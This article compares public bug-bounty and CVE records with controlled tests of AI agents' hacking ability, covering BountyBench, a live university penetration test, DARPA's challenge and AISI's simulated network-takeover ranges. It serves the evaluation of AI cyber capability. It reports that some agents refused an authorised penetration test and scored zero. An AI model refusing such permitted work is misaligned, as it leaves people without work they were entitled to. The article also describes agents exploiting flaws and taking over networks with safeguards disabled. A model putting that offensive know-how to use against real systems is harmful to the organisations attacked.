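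The ledger is thus a fairly good record of reports, including some that went wrong, but not of attempts. Anthropic lists hashes only for findings that it has reported or plans to report, so the 7,349 entries cover at most a fifth of its 37,966 candidates. Even the candidates don't include every attempt, because Anthropic defines them as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced. A run in which the model reads a file and finds nothing produces neither, so it doesn't appear in the public figures. Anthropic reports how many projects it has sent findings to (680), but not how many it searched without finding anything.

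In its November update, Anthropic lowered its totals for findings it had reported to maintainers and findings they had acknowledged, after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings.

A company that wanted to prove its success rate could publish a list of its targets, the number of runs on each and the budget before starting, then publish the outcome of every run afterwards. If the targets had to stay secret, it could publish a hash of the list instead. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason. The company could still make a few private runs first and register only the targets that looked promising, which would inflate the registered rate a little.

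## Do controlled tests agree with the public record?

A controlled test provides most of the information a company would have to register in advance to prove its success rate. Researchers assign the targets, so the operator can't steer the agent towards easy ones. They set the number of attempts and count the failures. They usually know which flaws the targets contain, so they can tell whether an agent missed a flaw or had none to find.

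Public records have other strengths. The flaws are in real systems that nobody prepared for the agent. Outsiders judge the reports, and they have to fix the flaws they accept and often pay for the reports. In a test, the researchers choose both the tasks and how they are scored, and some of them also build the agent or sell the model.

### Real bounties with known answers

BountyBench, a test from Stanford CRFM, comes closest to a controlled version of bounty earnings. Its 40 flaws, in 25 open-source systems, had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw is used for three tasks. In Detect, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, and must find a flaw and prove it with a working exploit. In Exploit, it gets the original report and must carry out the attack described there. In Patch, it must repair the flaw without breaking anything else.

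Detect is the hardest task to mark, because an agent could exploit a flaw other than the intended one. The researchers therefore run the exploit on the flawed version and on versions that each have one known flaw repaired. If it works on the flawed version and fails on a repaired one, the agent has found the flaw that was repaired. For example, Lunary, a platform for AI developers, had an IDOR that let a user delete another organisation's project. An exploit that deletes the project before the repair but not after it must depend on that IDOR.

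This method normally gives an agent credit only for flaws already on the researchers' list. A new flaw would count only if the exploit did visible damage, such as taking the server down. On HackerOne, by contrast, an unknown flaw earns the bounty, while a known one earns two points as a duplicate.

The researchers tested eight agents in spring 2025 and gave each up to three attempts at every task. The table shows four of the agents. Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and the researchers wrote the custom agents.

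| Agent (2025) | Detect | Value of flaws detected | Token cost of Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | $3,720 | $123 | 47.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 5% | $1,350 | $185 | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | $1,025 | $203 | 67.5% | 60% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | $0 | $368 | 37.5% | 35% |

The best agent found 5 of the 40 flaws. The eight agents' bounties for the flaws they detected add up to $9,700, so none of them found the flaw worth $30,485.

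On BountyBench, the bugs Codex CLI found were worth about 30 times its token cost, whereas XBOW's agent earned less on HackerOne in 2025 than it cost to run. These results are compatible because every BountyBench system contained a flaw that someone had paid a bounty for, and no rival could report it first. On HackerOne, running an agent also costs money on sites where it finds nothing, and it earns no bounty if another hunter reports the flaw first.

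One of the o3 agents found five flaws and the other found none. The difference came from their scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. A test score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, as a HackerOne rank does.

The custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 27 flaws when given the report but found only two by itself. Bounty records can't show that difference, because hunters must stop soon after proving a flaw. When the researchers named only the type of flaw, the eight agents' Detect total nearly doubled, to $18,705. An operator who points an agent at one class of flaw, as XBOW did, gives it much the same help.

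### Agents and professionals on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test, with ten security professionals and several AI agents working on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 computers. All participants had the same student-level account and the same kind of virtual machine. The researchers asked the professionals for at least ten hours of work and counted the first ten hours of their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel, and a separate module checks findings before submission.

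Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for informational to 8 for critical, plus points for how hard the flaw was to find and exploit. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it scored less. The table lists some of the 15 entrants with findings.

| Entrant | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
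| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third-best professional | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The result doesn't depend much on the scoring, because the same version of ARTEMIS also came second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. The scoring mattered a great deal for the third-best professional, who found as many valid flaws as the winner, and more severe ones, but scored lower on complexity. HackerOne's reputation system gives no points for complexity, so it would probably have ranked this person much higher.

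The existing agents did worse than most of the professionals. They mainly submitted the kind of flaw an automated scanner finds, and they stopped early. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task and scored nothing, although ARTEMIS ran on the same models without refusals. The o3 version of Codex CLI refused 14.1 percent of the time in BountyBench. A score of zero can therefore reflect a model's safety training and is weak evidence of what the model could do under different instructions.

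ARTEMIS was less accurate than most of the professionals. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, while 82 percent of the better ARTEMIS version's submissions were valid and 55 percent of the GPT-5 version's. For instance, ARTEMIS reported successful logins when the site had sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the professionals found a critical flaw in a remote-control web page where ARTEMIS reported only lesser problems. But both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server that all ten professionals missed because modern browsers would not load the page.

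Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that it had missed but people had found. It found each of them with at least one level of hint. They concluded that it mainly struggled to notice the flaws, since it could carry out the attacks. BountyBench's gap between Detect and Exploit fits that conclusion.

According to the paper's abstract, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version, which used GPT-5, came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

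The study's ten hours are short compared with most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks, and its sample was too small for statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. The researchers also designed both the scoring and ARTEMIS, the agent that did well on it, though they published the agent's code.

### A competition with planted flaws

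DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched open-source programs for flaws and repaired them for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for access to language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 48 scored challenges contained 63 flaws. The organisers modelled most of these on old flaws but wrote them by hand, so that a model couldn't have read about them in training. Eight challenges had no planted flaw.

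A system earned one or two points for an input that demonstrated a flaw and three to six for a repair. Slow submissions lost up to half their value, and wrong ones reduced the system's score for the whole challenge. A system lost 6 percent of its points on a challenge if half of its submissions were wrong, and 13 percent if 60 percent were wrong.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points. The security company Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, and the last team scored 9.6. If each flaw could score only once, the winner's 79.6 points for demonstrations mean that it proved at least 40 of the 63 flaws. This is a far higher share than any BountyBench agent found, but the teams' task was often narrower. In 32 of the 48 challenges, their systems only had to search a specified set of recent code changes.

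The ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for demonstrations, 70.1, but finished sixth because it lost most of its points for repairs to a bug in its submission software. The teams Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making much progress partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to whether the systems kept running.

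Theori would have come second if accuracy hadn't counted. It lost 16.3 points, mostly because of bursts of wrong submissions on a few challenges. On HackerOne it might have lost much less, since reports closed as informative don't lower an account's reputation.

### Simulated attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether a model can go on from a first break-in to take over a network, which bounty hunters aren't allowed to do. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which the model must get from a starting point to a set goal.

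In the test range "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a small, undefended network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Within weeks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower".

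Models had largely caught up with these ranges by mid-2026, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route from start to finish, so the model has to work out how to reach the research department's administrator account. AISI published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

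| Range | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

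An infrastructure fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra.

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as wide as 3 successes against 6 would still appear about a quarter of the time. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra are much firmer, because a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would complete 12 out of 12 runs only about 5 percent of the time.

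The costs are also unusually informative because they leave out no failed runs. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* leads with the fastest run, which cost about $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, as with the $50 run that found the OpenBSD flaw.

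Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended because a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. AISI also disabled the models' own cyber safeguards, so someone using the public versions wouldn't get the same results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from the NCSC's Peter Haigh that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

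### Two models on the same tasks

Outsiders can rarely compare two models by their bounties or CVEs, because different people used the models on different targets at different times. Anthropic avoided this problem by testing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview on the same tasks.

In the Firefox test, the models had to turn known flaws into working exploits. Anthropic's April post left out the exact number of attempts, but *Firefox 147*, a digest of the report that Anthropic published with the model, lists 250, or five at each of 50 groups of crashes. Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4 percent of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.8 percent. With partial successes included, the rates were 84.0 and 15.2 percent.

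In the open-source test, Anthropic graded the worst crash the models could cause from each of about 7,000 entry points on a five-tier scale, from the most basic crashes (tier 1) to full control of the program (tier 5).

| Worst crash | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many low-tier crashes as Opus 4.6. The much larger difference was in its ability to exploit flaws, both here and in Firefox. A CVE records that a flaw exists, whether or not the finder could exploit it, so a CVE count would at best have reflected the difference in crashes.

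Anthropic designed and ran both tests on its own models. AISI's results give some independent support, because when Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 came second to it.

### Where tests and records disagree

In the summer of 2025, AI agents looked better in the public record than in controlled tests. XBOW's agent led the US ranking, while HackerOne's Prins said that such tools didn't yet excel in business impact. Tests from that year mostly support Prins. The best BountyBench agent missed seven of every eight flaws, and the existing agents in the university study mainly submitted flaws that a scanner would find. ARTEMIS is the exception, but even its better version lagged behind the best professional on complexity.

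An agent with a low score in controlled tests can still top a leaderboard if it tries enough targets. At 12.5 percent, the best rate in BountyBench, an agent could match XBOW's 433 accepted reports by testing about 3,500 sites with one comparable flaw each, a small fraction of the targets on HackerOne. This is only an illustration, because XBOW used a different agent and tested different sites.

In the spring of 2026, the public record understated what Mythos Preview could do. The model did far better than earlier ones in controlled tests, but in April only one CVE explicitly credited Project Glasswing, the programme built around it. Opus 4.6 had already found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox alone, so ranking the two models by their public finds that month would have put the weaker one first. The record lagged because most of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

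Later public results can show the limits of a controlled test. Mythos Preview did very well in the tests on Firefox and the open-source programs, but only one of its five findings in curl was a vulnerability. Neither test measured how many new flaws the model could find in code that similar tools had already searched. The Firefox test gave it the flaws, and the other test gave it thousands of places to look.

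The sharpest contrast comes from FireCompass, which reports that its agent scored 100 percent on the benchmarks it tried. Yet organisations accepted only 19 of the 150 reports the agent submitted on HackerOne in a quarter. Many of the others were duplicates, which a benchmark doesn't have, and a third were marked "informative", meaning the organisation saw no need to act. A benchmark contains only flaws that its designers consider worth finding, so a perfect score doesn't show whether an agent can recognise a flaw that an organisation won't care about.

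### Saturation

Once a model solves every task in a test, the test can't measure further improvement. AISI uses a separate set of short hacking tasks to estimate the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks rated at eight hours or more in every attempt, even with a low token limit. Without the limit, AISI couldn't calculate an estimate for the newest models because they hardly ever failed.

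Harder tests take a long time to build and may not stay hard for long. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models have now solved it in every completed run, so it can distinguish them only by time and cost.

In two comparisons, scores on one test didn't predict results on another. In an AISI comparison covered in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, but then failed every attempt at Zero Energy. In the university study, GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent of a standard set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a hacker has to recover a hidden string of text, with the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9 percent with CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attributed that difference to chance. On the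 live network, with the same model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and CyAgent 19.4.

A company that wants to advertise a score of 100 percent can also pick saturated benchmarks, which many systems already solve, much as it can pick the leaderboard filters that rank it highest.

### Leaked answers

Language models learn from public text, including reports of real flaws. A model that has read such a report may recall the flaw in a test without being able to find one like it. BountyBench checked for this. Of the $9,700 in bounties that its agents detected, $7,920 were for flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. The agents could have relied partly on memory for the remaining $1,780.

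That protection weakens over time. Newer models have probably trained on data from after BountyBench's release in May 2025, when all 40 flaws were already public. Stanford CRFM also published the benchmark's code and run logs. If a 2026 model detected half the flaws, it would be hard to know how much of the improvement came from skill.

Test designers can avoid leaks by writing new flaws, as DARPA's organisers did, or by building a private network and cutting off the internet, as AISI does. However, hand-written flaws may be easier or harder than those developers leave by accident, and finding out which requires comparing the two. Leaks are much less of a problem for bug bounties and CVEs, since a flaw nobody has reported can't be in the training data. If an agent reports an already published flaw on HackerOne, the report is marked as a duplicate.

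### Missing defenders

Real attackers have to avoid being caught, but AISI says its earlier ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added some defensive tools but no people to respond. The university network had defenders, but they let the testers carry on.

Bug bounty records are also weak evidence of whether an agent can avoid detection. Hunters have the organisation's permission, so setting off alarms usually risks little more than a blocked connection, and their reports don't record whether anyone noticed. XBOW's and FireCompass's agents did face firewalls and other protections on real websites, which most tests leave out. But a high rank is no better than a perfect score on Zero Energy as evidence that an agent could stay hidden inside a company for weeks.

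Other features of tests, such as token limits, simple scaffolds and refusals, make models look weaker than they are. AISI treats its results as a minimum, and noted after the Zero Energy runs that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could improve them. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at Zero Energy show that it couldn't solve the range with AISI's setup and budget, but a determined attacker might have got further with the same model.
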